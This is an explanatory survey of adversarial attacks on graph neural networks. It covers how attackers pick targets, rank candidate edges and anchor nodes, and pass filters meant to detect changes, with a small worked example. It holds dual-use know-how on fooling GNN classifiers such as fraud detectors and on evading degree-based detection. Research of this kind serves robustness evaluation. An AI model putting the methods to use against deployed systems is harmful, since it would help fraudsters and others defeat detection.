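# How attackers choose which nodes and edges to change in graph neural network attacks

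## Graph neural networks, attacks on them and why candidates must be ranked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links between pairs of them (edges). The nodes may be papers linked by citations, people linked by friendships or bank accounts linked by payments. For each node, the model computes a vector from the features of the node and its neighbours, then uses that vector to classify the node or rank it against others. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve areas of use, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection, and treats GNNs as the default class of model for data with relational structure.

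Because a node's output depends on its neighbours, someone who can add or delete edges can change that output without touching the node's own features. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-card fraudster who makes several transactions with a few high-credit users, creating edges that help the fraudster escape a GNN-based detector. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind an adversarial attack, and the model under attack the victim model. Attackers who want to stay unnoticed can change only a little, so they must choose, from millions of possible edge additions and deletions, the few that will do the most harm.

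### Graphs, features and homophily

The edges of a graph with $N$ nodes can be written as an $N \times N$ table called the adjacency matrix $A$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Most attack studies use undirected graphs, in which $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$, so each edge sets two entries to 1. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. In a citation graph, each column usually stands for a word, and a 1 means that the paper contains that word. The degree $d_i$ of node $i$ is the number of its edges, or the sum of row $i$ of $A$.

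The later sections use the following eight-node graph as a worked example. Its edges are 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3, 5-6, 5-7, 5-8, 6-7 and 1-5. Each node holds two or three words from a vocabulary of six. Words a, b and c indicate the first of two classes, and d, e and f indicate the second.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | a, b |
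| 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | a, c |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | b, c |
| 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | d, e, f |
| 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | d, e |
| 7 | 5, 6 | 2 | d, f |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | c, e |

Nodes 1 to 4 hold only first-class words, nodes 5 to 7 hold only second-class words, and node 8 holds one of each. Seven of the nine edges join nodes whose words indicate the same class. This tendency of connected nodes to share a class is called homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. Citation graphs are homophilous because papers mostly cite others on similar topics. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a large re-evaluation of published attacks, uses two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel.

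The usual task is semi-supervised node classification, in which a few nodes have known labels and the model predicts the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class in the Cora citation graph, about 5% of its nodes in total, but gave the model the features and edges of every paper. Some earlier methods built in homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to be connected, by penalising different predictions for connected nodes during training. Kipf and Welling dropped this penalty, arguing that an edge may carry information other than similarity. Their model still averages over neighbours, which encourages similar predictions for connected nodes, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*.

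An attacker can exploit this by connecting nodes of different classes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) examined the changes their attack, Metattack, made to the citation graph Cora-ML. Of these changes, 71.4% added edges between nodes of different classes and 15.3% deleted edges between nodes of the same class.

### The graph convolutional network

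Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard GNN in this literature. It updates the vectors of all nodes at once, layer by layer:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current vectors, one row per node, starting with the feature matrix $H^{(0)} = X$. The model learns the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ in training and uses the same matrix to recombine the components of every node's vector. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that the average includes a node's own features as well as its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degrees in $\tilde{A}$, so its $i$-th diagonal entry is $d_i + 1$. Multiplying by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides scales each edge down according to the degrees at its two ends. The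 function $\sigma$ is non-linear, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The degree scaling matters most to an attacker, and it is easier to read for a single node. Wu and colleagues write the averaging step, without the learned weights, as

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,h_i + \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,h_j$$

The first term is the node's own contribution, which shrinks as its degree grows. In the sum, $A_{ij}$ limits the contributions to actual neighbours, and the square root scales each one down by both nodes' degrees, so a neighbour with many edges counts for less than one with few. In the example, node 4 has degree 1 and its neighbour, node 1, has degree 4. Node 4 therefore keeps 1/2 of its own vector and takes in $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 5}$, or about 0.32, of node 1's. A new edge to node 4 would bring in another vector and weaken the existing contributions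 by raising node 4's degree.

The scaling also has a numerical purpose. Kipf and Welling adopted this form because repeated use of a simpler one could make values explode or vanish in a deep network. Their usual model has only two layers. With $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ as shorthand, it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

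The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each row of $Z$ holds one node's class probabilities. The two layers perform two rounds of averaging, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. An attacker can therefore affect a target node's prediction by changing its neighbours' edges as well as its own.

This formula is awkward to analyse because ReLU sits between the two rounds. Without it, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes

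$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right)$$

The product $XW$ gives each node a score for each class from its own features alone. Multiplying by $\hat{A}^2$ then spreads these scores over the graph. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for nodes $v$ and $u$ is the total weight of all two-step routes from $v$ to $u$, where a step may also stay in place. In the example, node 4's weights are 0.35 on itself, 0.22 on node 1, 0.08 on each of nodes 2 and 3, and 0.06 on node 5. Nodes 6, 7 and 8 are too far away to contribute. A little evidence for the second class therefore reaches node 4 through the edge 1-5 even before any attack.

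Wu and colleagues suspected that most of the GCN's benefit comes from local averaging and little from the non-linear step, and they found the linear model about as accurate on citation and social networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) had already used the linear form as a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim. Its attack, Nettack, compares the log-probabilities of two classes, so the normalising part of softmax cancels and leaves the difference between two entries of $\hat{A}^2XW$. With $W$ fixed, changing edges affects only $\hat{A}^2$, so the attacker can compute the effect without retraining. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) also uses the linear form, because computing $\hat{A}^2X$ once in advance saves much of the time and memory that training needs.

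### Aims, timing and budget

A targeted attack tries to change the predictions for particular nodes, called target nodes, while a global attack tries to lower the model's accuracy over the whole graph. "Targeted" has a narrower meaning in work on images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for an attack that forces one chosen wrong label. In the graph literature, an attack that causes any wrong label on a target node usually counts as targeted.

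Zügner and colleagues also separate direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, from influencer attacks, which work only through other nodes. Influencer attacks are much harder. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before any attack, 67% after an influencer attack through five neighbours, and 1% after a direct attack.

Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker waits until the victim model has trained on the clean graph, then changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the victim trains on it. Poisoning suits the usual experimental setting, in which the nodes to be predicted are already in the graph during training. It is harder to plan, because the attacker has to anticipate how the changes will affect training, but it is not necessarily less effective. When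 Ngo and colleagues allowed Nettack one change per target on undefended models, its average misclassification rate (the share of target nodes that the victim gets wrong) was 27.76% for evasion and 32.48% for poisoning.

Poisoning and evasion can also do damage in different ways. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to alter 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, then tested the weights trained on each version of the graph on the other version. Accuracy with the clean graph's weights fell only from 0.85 to 0.83 when the model was run on the altered graph. Weights trained on the altered graph gave an accuracy of only about 0.5, even on the clean graph. The altered edges did their damage during training, so they would have seemed nearly harmless in an evasion test.

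The budget $\Delta$ is the maximum number of changes. If $A'$ and $X'$ are the matrices after the attack, Zügner and colleagues require

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where the condition $u<v$ counts each undirected edge once. For global attacks the budget is normally a share of the existing edges; Jin and colleagues go from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. For targeted attacks it is a small number per target, from one to five in the experiments of Jin and colleagues and of Ngo and colleagues. Zügner and colleagues instead allowed the target's degree plus two, because they had observed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack. A result at "budget five" and a result at "degree plus two" are not comparable without knowing the targets' degrees.

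Success has a finer measure than right or wrong. The margin of a node $v$ with true class $y$ is

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the margin is 0.3. Below zero, the prediction is wrong. An edge that brings the margin from 0.3 down to 0.05 has changed no prediction, but it has done most of the work, and an attacker who counted only errors would overlook it.

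### What the attacker knows

The information at hand decides which criteria an attacker can use at all. Five levels cover most of the literature.

| Attacker | Sees | Can therefore use |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-only | the edges | degree and other measures of position in the graph |
| Structure-and-features | edges and node features | similarity between the features of two nodes |
| Grey-box | edges, features and training labels | a surrogate model |
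| Query | the victim's outputs | trial changes, tested on the victim itself |
| White-box | everything, including the victim's parameters | direct calculation on the victim |

Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2021) designed the attack in *Structack* for the structure-only level, where it uses network centrality and network similarity. Nettack and Metattack are grey-box attacks, as are those compared by Ngo and colleagues, who consider white-box access often unrealistic and chose the grey-box level as a compromise between realism and the ability to diagnose weaknesses. The query level is hard to rank against the others because an attacker who can observe a model's outputs may know nothing about its training labels.

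Authors define attack terms differently, especially "black-box". For Ngo and colleagues, a black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Xu and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can keep submitting inputs and reading the outputs, which is a considerable power. Their "grey-box" attacker first trains a generator of adversarial examples with full access to a model. A claim that an attack works on a black box therefore means little without the author's definition.

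All five levels assume that the attacker sees the whole graph, which few real attackers would. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the part of the graph nearest the target. A direct attack still did significant damage with 10% of the graph visible, but an influencer attack needed about 75%. The evidence that global attacks work with a partial view is weaker. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and allowed changes to 10% of the edges. The GCN's misclassification rate rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer, another citation graph, it went from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error.

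### The size of the choice

Most experiments use a handful of public graphs. The figures below come from Jin and colleagues for the first four graphs and from Ngo and colleagues for the last three. The number of pairs is calculated from the number of nodes.

| Graph | Kind | Nodes | Edges | Pairs of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (usual cut) | citations | 2,485 | 5,069 | 3.09 million |
| Citeseer (usual cut) | citations | 2,110 | 3,668 | 2.22 million |
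| Polblogs | blogs, no node features | 1,222 | 16,714 | 0.75 million |
| PubMed | citations | 19,717 | 44,338 | 194 million |
| Chameleon | heterophilous | 2,277 | 36,101 | 2.59 million |
| Squirrel | heterophilous | 5,201 | 217,073 | 13.5 million |
| OGB-ARXIV | large benchmark | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 14.3 billion |

Several versions of Cora are in use, so reported sizes differ. Kipf and Welling's version has 2,708 papers (nodes) and 5,429 links (edges). Attack studies usually keep only the largest connected component, the largest set of papers that can all be reached from one another along edges, which has 2,485 nodes. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) still uses this component. Ngo and colleagues list the full graph's node count with the component's edge count. Cora-ML, the graph in the Nettack and Metattack experiments, is a separate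 dataset with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

In the usual version of Cora, 2,485 nodes form 2,485 × 2,484 / 2 = 3,086,370 pairs. Roughly one pair in 600 has an edge, which the attacker could delete, and the attacker could add an edge to any other pair. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 253 changes. The number of ways to pick 253 pairs out of 3.09 million has more than 1,100 digits, so Zügner and Günnemann rule out exhaustive search. Even an attacker who may change only the edges of one node has 2,484 pairs to consider and about 785 trillion ways to choose five of them. The attacker also cannot approach a good solution in tiny steps, as with the brightness of a pixel, because an edge is either there or not.

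Attackers therefore rank the candidates. They give each one (a node, an existing edge or an unconnected pair) a score that estimates how much harm a change there would do. Many attacks then proceed greedily, making the change with the highest score, recomputing the scores on the altered graph and repeating until the budget runs out. A greedy attacker may miss two changes that do harm only in combination. On Cora, 253 rounds over all pairs require about 780 million scores, which is feasible if each score is quick to compute. The amount of computation becomes decisive on larger graphs. On OGB-ARXIV, only three of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues tested finished within their 120-hour limit.

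Early experiments suggest that ranking candidate edges makes an attack more effective than choosing any plausible edge. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a baseline that joins the target to random nodes of other classes. With the same budget for both attacks, the GCN on Cora-ML classified 61% of the targets correctly after the random additions and 1% after Nettack. This comparison was uneven because Nettack could also alter features. They also ran a fairer comparison on DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from edges alone, so both attacks could change only edges. The share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 46% with random edges and to 2% with Nettack.

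Global attacks show a smaller gap. Zügner and Günnemann's baseline, DICE, uses the true class of every node to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. At a 5% budget, it raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 18.0%. The best version of Metattack, which used far fewer labels, raised it to 24.5%. Connecting nodes from different classes is evidently a sound rule, but it doesn't determine which of the many eligible pairs to choose.

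The eight-node graph is small enough to work through this choice by hand. Node 4 is the target, and the attacker may add one edge to it to push its prediction from the first class towards the second. Node 4 already has an edge to node 1, so the six candidates are edges to nodes 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Commonly used criteria lead to different choices among them.

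## Setting the targets, the permitted changes and the candidate list

The list of six candidates for node 4 would be different if the attacker had a different target, could delete edges, or controlled node 1 instead of node 4. Whatever score the attacker uses, it can only choose edges from this list.

### Which nodes to target

In a targeted attack the targets are fixed in advance, although evaluators who pick easy ones will make the attack look stronger than it is. A global attacker can choose which nodes to target. Every node counts equally toward accuracy, so an attacker who only wants to lower it should use the budget on nodes whose predictions can be flipped with few changes.

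Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, looked for properties that predict which nodes an attack will flip. They ran an existing attack on a GCN and tested how well five properties distinguished the nodes that flipped from those that didn't: degree, PageRank, eigenvector centrality, clustering coefficient and margin. Degree and margin were the best predictors in most cases. This makes sense because a new neighbour has more influence on a node with few others, and a node with a small margin is already close to the decision boundary.

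Their method, partial graph attack (PGA), turns this into a selection rule. The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the nodes to be predicted, so PGA uses the gap $m_v$ between the model's two highest scores for node $v$, whichever class is correct. It keeps the nodes that satisfy

$$t_p < m_v < t_m \quad\text{and}\quad d_v < t_d$$

The lower limit $t_p$ removes nodes that the model is so unsure about that it has probably misclassified them already. The limits $t_m$ and $t_d$ remove nodes that the model classifies too confidently or that are too well connected. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a GCN after evasion attacks that changed 5% of the edges. GreedyRBCD was the strongest earlier attack in this comparison.

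| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| GreedyRBCD | 68.9 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| PGA, random targets | 70.0 | 63.4 | 44.6 |
| PGA, degree filter only | 68.3 | 61.6 | 30.7 |
| PGA, all filters | 66.3 | 61.1 | 30.0 |

Selecting targets lowers accuracy by 2 to 15 points more than choosing them at random, and the degree filter alone produces much of that difference. The advantage over GreedyRBCD is smaller, and on PubMed there is none. When Zhu and colleagues aimed PGA at robust nodes on Cora, accuracy fell only to 75.5%. When they attacked the 276 selected Cora nodes one at a time, 229 flipped after one added edge and the other 47 after two. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from nodes that a single added edge could flip, and the selection rule doesn't help an attacker who needs to flip a particular well-connected node.

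GreedyRBCD comes close because its loss function, the quantity that the attack tries to increase, already favours fragile nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) showed that the usual loss, cross-entropy, wastes much of a global budget. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. It keeps rising as $p$ approaches zero, so an attack can increase it by lowering $p$ further on nodes that are already misclassified. On large graphs the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. The paper replaces cross-entropy with the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin, which is steepest at the decision boundary and nearly flat far from it. The attack then uses little of its budget on nodes that are far from the boundary, whether they are classified correctly or not. PGA also uses this loss, in addition to its filters.

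### Additions, deletions and other changes

Attacks usually add more edges than they delete, as Metattack does on Cora-ML. One reason is that a Cora node with four neighbours allows only four deletions but 2,480 additions. Another is that a deletion can only remove influence. In a homophilous graph, a node that loses one neighbour still has its own features and other neighbours, mostly of the same class. Deleting node 4's only edge would help the defender, because it would cut off the little evidence for the second class that reaches node 4 through node 1. Adding the edge 4-5 would bring in $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 6}$, or about 0.24, of node 5's vector in one round of averaging.

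Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, provide a more direct comparison. They study counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a graph that would have altered a prediction. Such methods mostly delete edges, while attacks mostly add them, and ATEX-CF does both. On Cora, the authors gave it a budget of 20 per target and raised the price of an addition while a deletion still cost 1:

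| Price of an addition | Targets flipped | Average additions | Average deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 42% | 0 | 1.78 |

When each addition uses 15 units of the edit budget, ATEX-CF can make only one, and its success rate barely falls. When each uses 21, it can make none, and its success rate falls to 42%. That figure probably understates what 20 deletions could do, since ATEX-CF also penalises large and implausible edits. Deletions are clearly useful too, since the method made slightly more of them than additions when both used the same amount of the budget.

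Some attacks can only delete edges because of how they store the graph. GradArgmax, an early attack, calculates a gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as an entry changes) for each stored entry of the adjacency matrix. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* explains that a sparse matrix stores only the existing edges, so unconnected pairs of nodes get no gradient and GradArgmax cannot consider connecting them. Storing the full matrix would solve this but would need far more memory.

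Rewiring replaces one edge with another. It counts as two changes under the usual budget, but it leaves the target's degree unchanged, which helps the attacker if someone is monitoring degrees.

The attacker may also change features. In experiments by Zügner and colleagues, edge changes moved the surrogate model's prediction more than feature changes did. Combining both worked best and needed about three changes to switch a target's predicted class. A budget that counts whole changes is poorly suited to features with continuous values, such as measurements.

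Node injection leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. *GUAP* (2023) adds a few new nodes with their own edges, aiming to change the model's prediction for the target without changing its predictions for other nodes.

### Which nodes the attacker controls

An attacker normally needs to control at least one end of an edge to change it. Zügner and colleagues therefore define a set of attacker nodes and allow only changes that involve at least one of them. On Cora, an influencer attack through five of the target's neighbours has 12,410 candidate node pairs, five times as many as a direct attack, but is much less effective.

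A budget that counts only edges leaves out the cost of gaining control of the nodes. *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, 2024), a thesis by a different Zhu, makes this argument for social networks, where the attacker must buy or hijack each account. Every additional account costs money and increases the risk of detection. An attack that selects the best partners for each target separately may use only five edges per target but need a new set of accounts each time.

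An attacker can instead acquire a few accounts and reuse them. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls these accounts anchor nodes. To attack any target, the attacker flips its connection to every anchor, adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it exists. The paper's algorithm, GUA, gives every node a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0. It goes through the labelled nodes, and whenever the current weights fail to change a node's predicted class, it finds the smallest adjustment that would. A cap on the overall size of the weights keeps the set of anchors small. After each pass, nodes with a weight above 0.5 become the anchors.

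GUA flipped the predictions for 84% of the test nodes on Cora with an average of 7.9 anchors. FGA, which uses gradients to choose new partners for every target, flipped 90% but used 1,406 different nodes. GUA computed its anchors with full access to a GCN, and the same anchors flipped 81% to 86% of nodes on three other models. On Polblogs, where nodes have many more edges, about 27 anchors flipped only 43%.

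The attack uses few accounts but many edges. Eight flipped edges is a lot for a Cora node, which has about four neighbours on average, so the new neighbours can easily outnumber the old. Low-degree nodes were again easier to attack. The nodes whose predicted class changed had an average degree of 4.29, compared with 7.08 for those whose class stayed the same.

Zang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing about eight anchors on Cora:

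| Choice of anchors | Targets flipped |
|---|---|
| Random nodes | 22% |
| Random nodes from the top tenth by degree | 27% |
| Random nodes of one class | 63% |
| Most confidently classified nodes of one class | 80% |
| GUA | 84% |

Most of the effect comes from choosing anchors of a single class, and high degree adds little. GUA's anchors nearly always shared a class, and nearly every successful attack moved the target's prediction to that class. As a result, the attack changed the predictions for 96.5% of the nodes from other classes but for none from the anchors' own class.

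Zhu's thesis addresses this by training several sets of anchors, by default two sets of five, along with a small GCN that assigns each target to a set. FGA flipped the most nodes on Cora, Citeseer and a Facebook graph when the attacks controlled the same number of nodes per target, but the several-set attack did best on all five graphs tested when they controlled the same number in total.

### Cutting the list

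The candidate list can be too long to score or store, even with the targets and permitted changes settled. The simplest way to get a gradient for every pair of nodes is to keep the whole adjacency matrix in memory, and its size grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table's memory column assumes four bytes per entry. The last column applies a formula from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* to a target of average degree, with a budget equal to that degree.

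| Graph | All pairs | Pairs at one target | One copy of the matrix | SGA's list for one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.09 million | 2,484 | 25 MB | about 21 |
| PubMed | 194 million | 19,716 | 1.6 GB | about 25 |
| Reddit | 27.1 billion | 232,964 | 217 GB | about 10,000 |

An attack needs several such arrays for its intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues put the total for PubMed at around 20 GB.

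SGA, the Simplified Gradient-based Attack, shortens the candidate list for a single target. Its candidates for deletion are the edges in the target's two-step neighbourhood, on which the target's prediction depends. For additions, it considers only nodes of the class that the surrogate model ranks second most likely for the target. If all classes were equally large, that would leave about 355 nodes on Cora and 6,600 on PubMed. SGA then computes a gradient for each possible edge from the target to these nodes and keeps only $\Delta$ of the nodes, where $\Delta$ is the number of edges the budget allows. For a direct attack, the list has roughly $d^2 + \Delta$ entries, where $d$ is the average degree. Whenever the attack adds an edge, the new neighbour's own neighbours come within two steps of the target, and SGA adds their edges to the list.

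For node 4 in the example, the neighbourhood consists of nodes 1 to 5 and the edges 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 1-5 and 2-3. The second-class nodes 5, 6 and 7 are possible endpoints for a new edge, and with a budget of one, SGA would keep only the one with the largest gradient. On PubMed, limiting the search in this way made SGA up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks and up to 5,753 times faster in influencer attacks, with competitive damage. The method is weaker on dense graphs, as the Reddit figure shows, because the neighbourhood within two steps of the target already contains thousands of edges.

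A global attack has no single neighbourhood to extract. PGA's choice of targets helps here as well, since only about 0.71 million of the 3.67 million pairs in its version of Cora include one of the 276 selected nodes. Geisler and colleagues shorten the list at random instead. Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), works as follows:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and give each a flip probability of zero.
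2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, and raise the probabilities of the pairs that would increase the loss.
3. Scale the probabilities back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
4. Discard the pairs whose probability is zero, or the lower half if more than half are above zero, and draw new pairs in their place.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, fine-tune the probabilities and use them to draw the final changes.

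The extra memory grows with $b$, not with the number of pairs, which allowed global attacks on a graph of 2.5 million nodes. GreedyRBCD samples blocks the same way but picks edges greedily.

On a large graph, random sampling misses nearly all the pairs. An attack that uses a block of one million pairs and replaces half of them in each of 50 rounds would consider about 26 million pairs, which is 13% of PubMed's pairs but under 0.2% of OGB-ARXIV's. Yet on small graphs PR-BCD matched an attack that considers every pair, over a wide range of block sizes. The block size mattered more on larger graphs. Sampling likely works because good edges are plentiful, so an attacker who needs several hundred of them does not have to find the very best ones. Zhu and colleagues noticed that many candidates tie for the highest gradient in each round.

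### Keeping changes unnoticed

Some candidates would do harm but might give the attacker away. Nettack removes these before it scores the rest with its surrogate model. Its main filter protects the degree distribution. In many real networks the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |\mathcal{D}_G| \left[\sum_{d_i \in \mathcal{D}_G} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

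where $\mathcal{D}_G$ lists all degrees of at least $d_{\min}$ in graph $G$, and $|\mathcal{D}_G|$ is their number. They fit one power law to the original degrees, another to the altered degrees and a third to both lists combined. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a law fits, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{altered}) - \ell(\text{combined})\right]$$

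When the two graphs follow the same power law, separate fits are barely better than a single shared fit, and $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This threshold is very strict, since two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. Changing an edge alters only two degrees, so the attacker can update the sum of logarithms in constant time for each candidate.

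Nettack still changed its targets' predicted classes with the filter on, and without the filter the degree distribution drifted steadily away from the original. But $\Lambda$ depends only on the list of degrees, so an edge between two classes gets the same result as an edge within one class if their endpoints have the same degrees. The test therefore cannot distinguish edges between classes, which do the most harm, from edges within a class.

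Other measures use more than the list of degrees. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* proposes measuring the relative change in degree assortativity, the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. Zhang and colleagues penalise each node's change in degree relative to its old degree, as well as changes in how many of its neighbours are connected to one another. Their degree penalty is $|\text{change}|/(1 + d_i)$, so adding the edge 4-5 gives a penalty of 1/2 at node 4 and 1/5 at node 5. Some attacks also require a minimum feature similarity between the nodes they connect.

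For feature changes, Nettack checks which words occur together. It lets the attacker delete any word, but add word $i$ to node $u$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words the node already has, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in any node, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that occur with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest value the left side could take. Node 4 has the words b and c, which occur with two and three other words, so the highest possible value is (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.42, and the threshold is 0.21. Word a occurs with both and passes. Word e occurs only with c, in node 8, and scores 0.17, while d and f score zero, so all three fail. The attacker may therefore add only word a, which belongs to the first class and is useless for this attack. On real data the filter is less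 restrictive, but it still blocks conspicuous choices. Without the filter, Nettack added "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

### What a real attacker could change

An edge can pass all these tests and still be impossible to create. Zhang and colleagues point out that an old article cannot cite a newer one, and that a new citation between two published papers is implausible. This objection matters because many experiments use citation graphs. Geisler and colleagues argue that unrestricted attacks let defenders measure a model's worst-case robustness. That is a good reason to run them, but the resulting error rates are weak evidence of how likely a real attack is to succeed.

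Limiting the attacker's access makes experiments more realistic. An evaluator can restrict the attacker nodes to accounts that someone could plausibly obtain, count the accounts as well as the edges, or penalize additions heavily, as ATEX-CF allows. These limits suit social and payment networks, where a hijacked account can form new connections. They are less useful for citation graphs, because controlling a published paper doesn't let anyone change its references. Node injection suits citation graphs better because a newly written paper can cite the target, and in an undirected graph that citation is treated the same as any other edge.

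*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* assumes an attacker who can reach only a subset of the nodes, may attack only a few of those, and has no access to the model's parameters. Such an attacker has to rank the nodes first, and the paper derives a score for this that resembles PageRank.

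## Ranking nodes by degree, PageRank and random-walk importance

An attacker who controls a few accounts may find it easier to edit their profiles than to create connections. Such an attacker chooses nodes and changes their features, but leaves every edge alone. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies this kind of attack when the attacker sees none of the model's predictions. The attacker picks a set $S$ of at most $r$ nodes, each with a degree of at most $m$, and adds the same small vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in $S$. The degree is capped because accounts with many connections, such as a celebrity's, are hard to hack. This is a global evasion attack, so the best nodes to change are those whose features affect the predictions for many others.

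### Centrality measures

The simplest ranking uses degree, since a node with many neighbours contributes to many averages. Betweenness looks at position instead, by counting the shortest paths that run through a node:

$$C_B(i) = \sum_{s<t} \frac{g_{st}(i)}{g_{st}}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are any two other nodes, $g_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between them, and $g_{st}(i)$ is the number of those paths that pass through $i$.

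PageRank, originally a ranking of web pages, imagines a walker who moves along a random edge with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's score $\pi_i$ is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run:

$$\pi_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_j}{d_j}$$

A neighbour divides its score among all its edges, so a neighbour with few edges passes on a larger share.

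The table gives these scores for the eight-node graph, with PageRank multiplied by 8 so that its average is 1. The last column is the random-walk score derived below.

| Nodes | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank × 8 | Random-walk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 4 | 14 | 1.705 | 1.554 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 4, 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.512 | 0.663 |

Every measure puts nodes 1 and 5 first. Betweenness cannot separate the other six because no shortest path between other nodes runs through them.

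Attackers also use eigenvector centrality, which makes a node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores; closeness, which is higher for nodes with shorter paths to all other nodes; and the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are connected. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) compares these three with degree, betweenness and average neighbour degree. Eigenvector centrality gave the strongest attack at every budget tested. But the attack had already used an explanation method to find the sensors that most influenced the target, and centrality only narrowed that list. The result doesn't show that eigenvector centrality would pick the best nodes from a whole graph.

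### The random-walk column sum

Ma and colleagues derive their score from the way a GCN averages features. They start with a loss that adds up, over all nodes, the gap between the highest class score and the score of the true class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \mathcal{L}_j = \sum_j \left(\max_k H_{jk} - H_{jy_j}\right)$$

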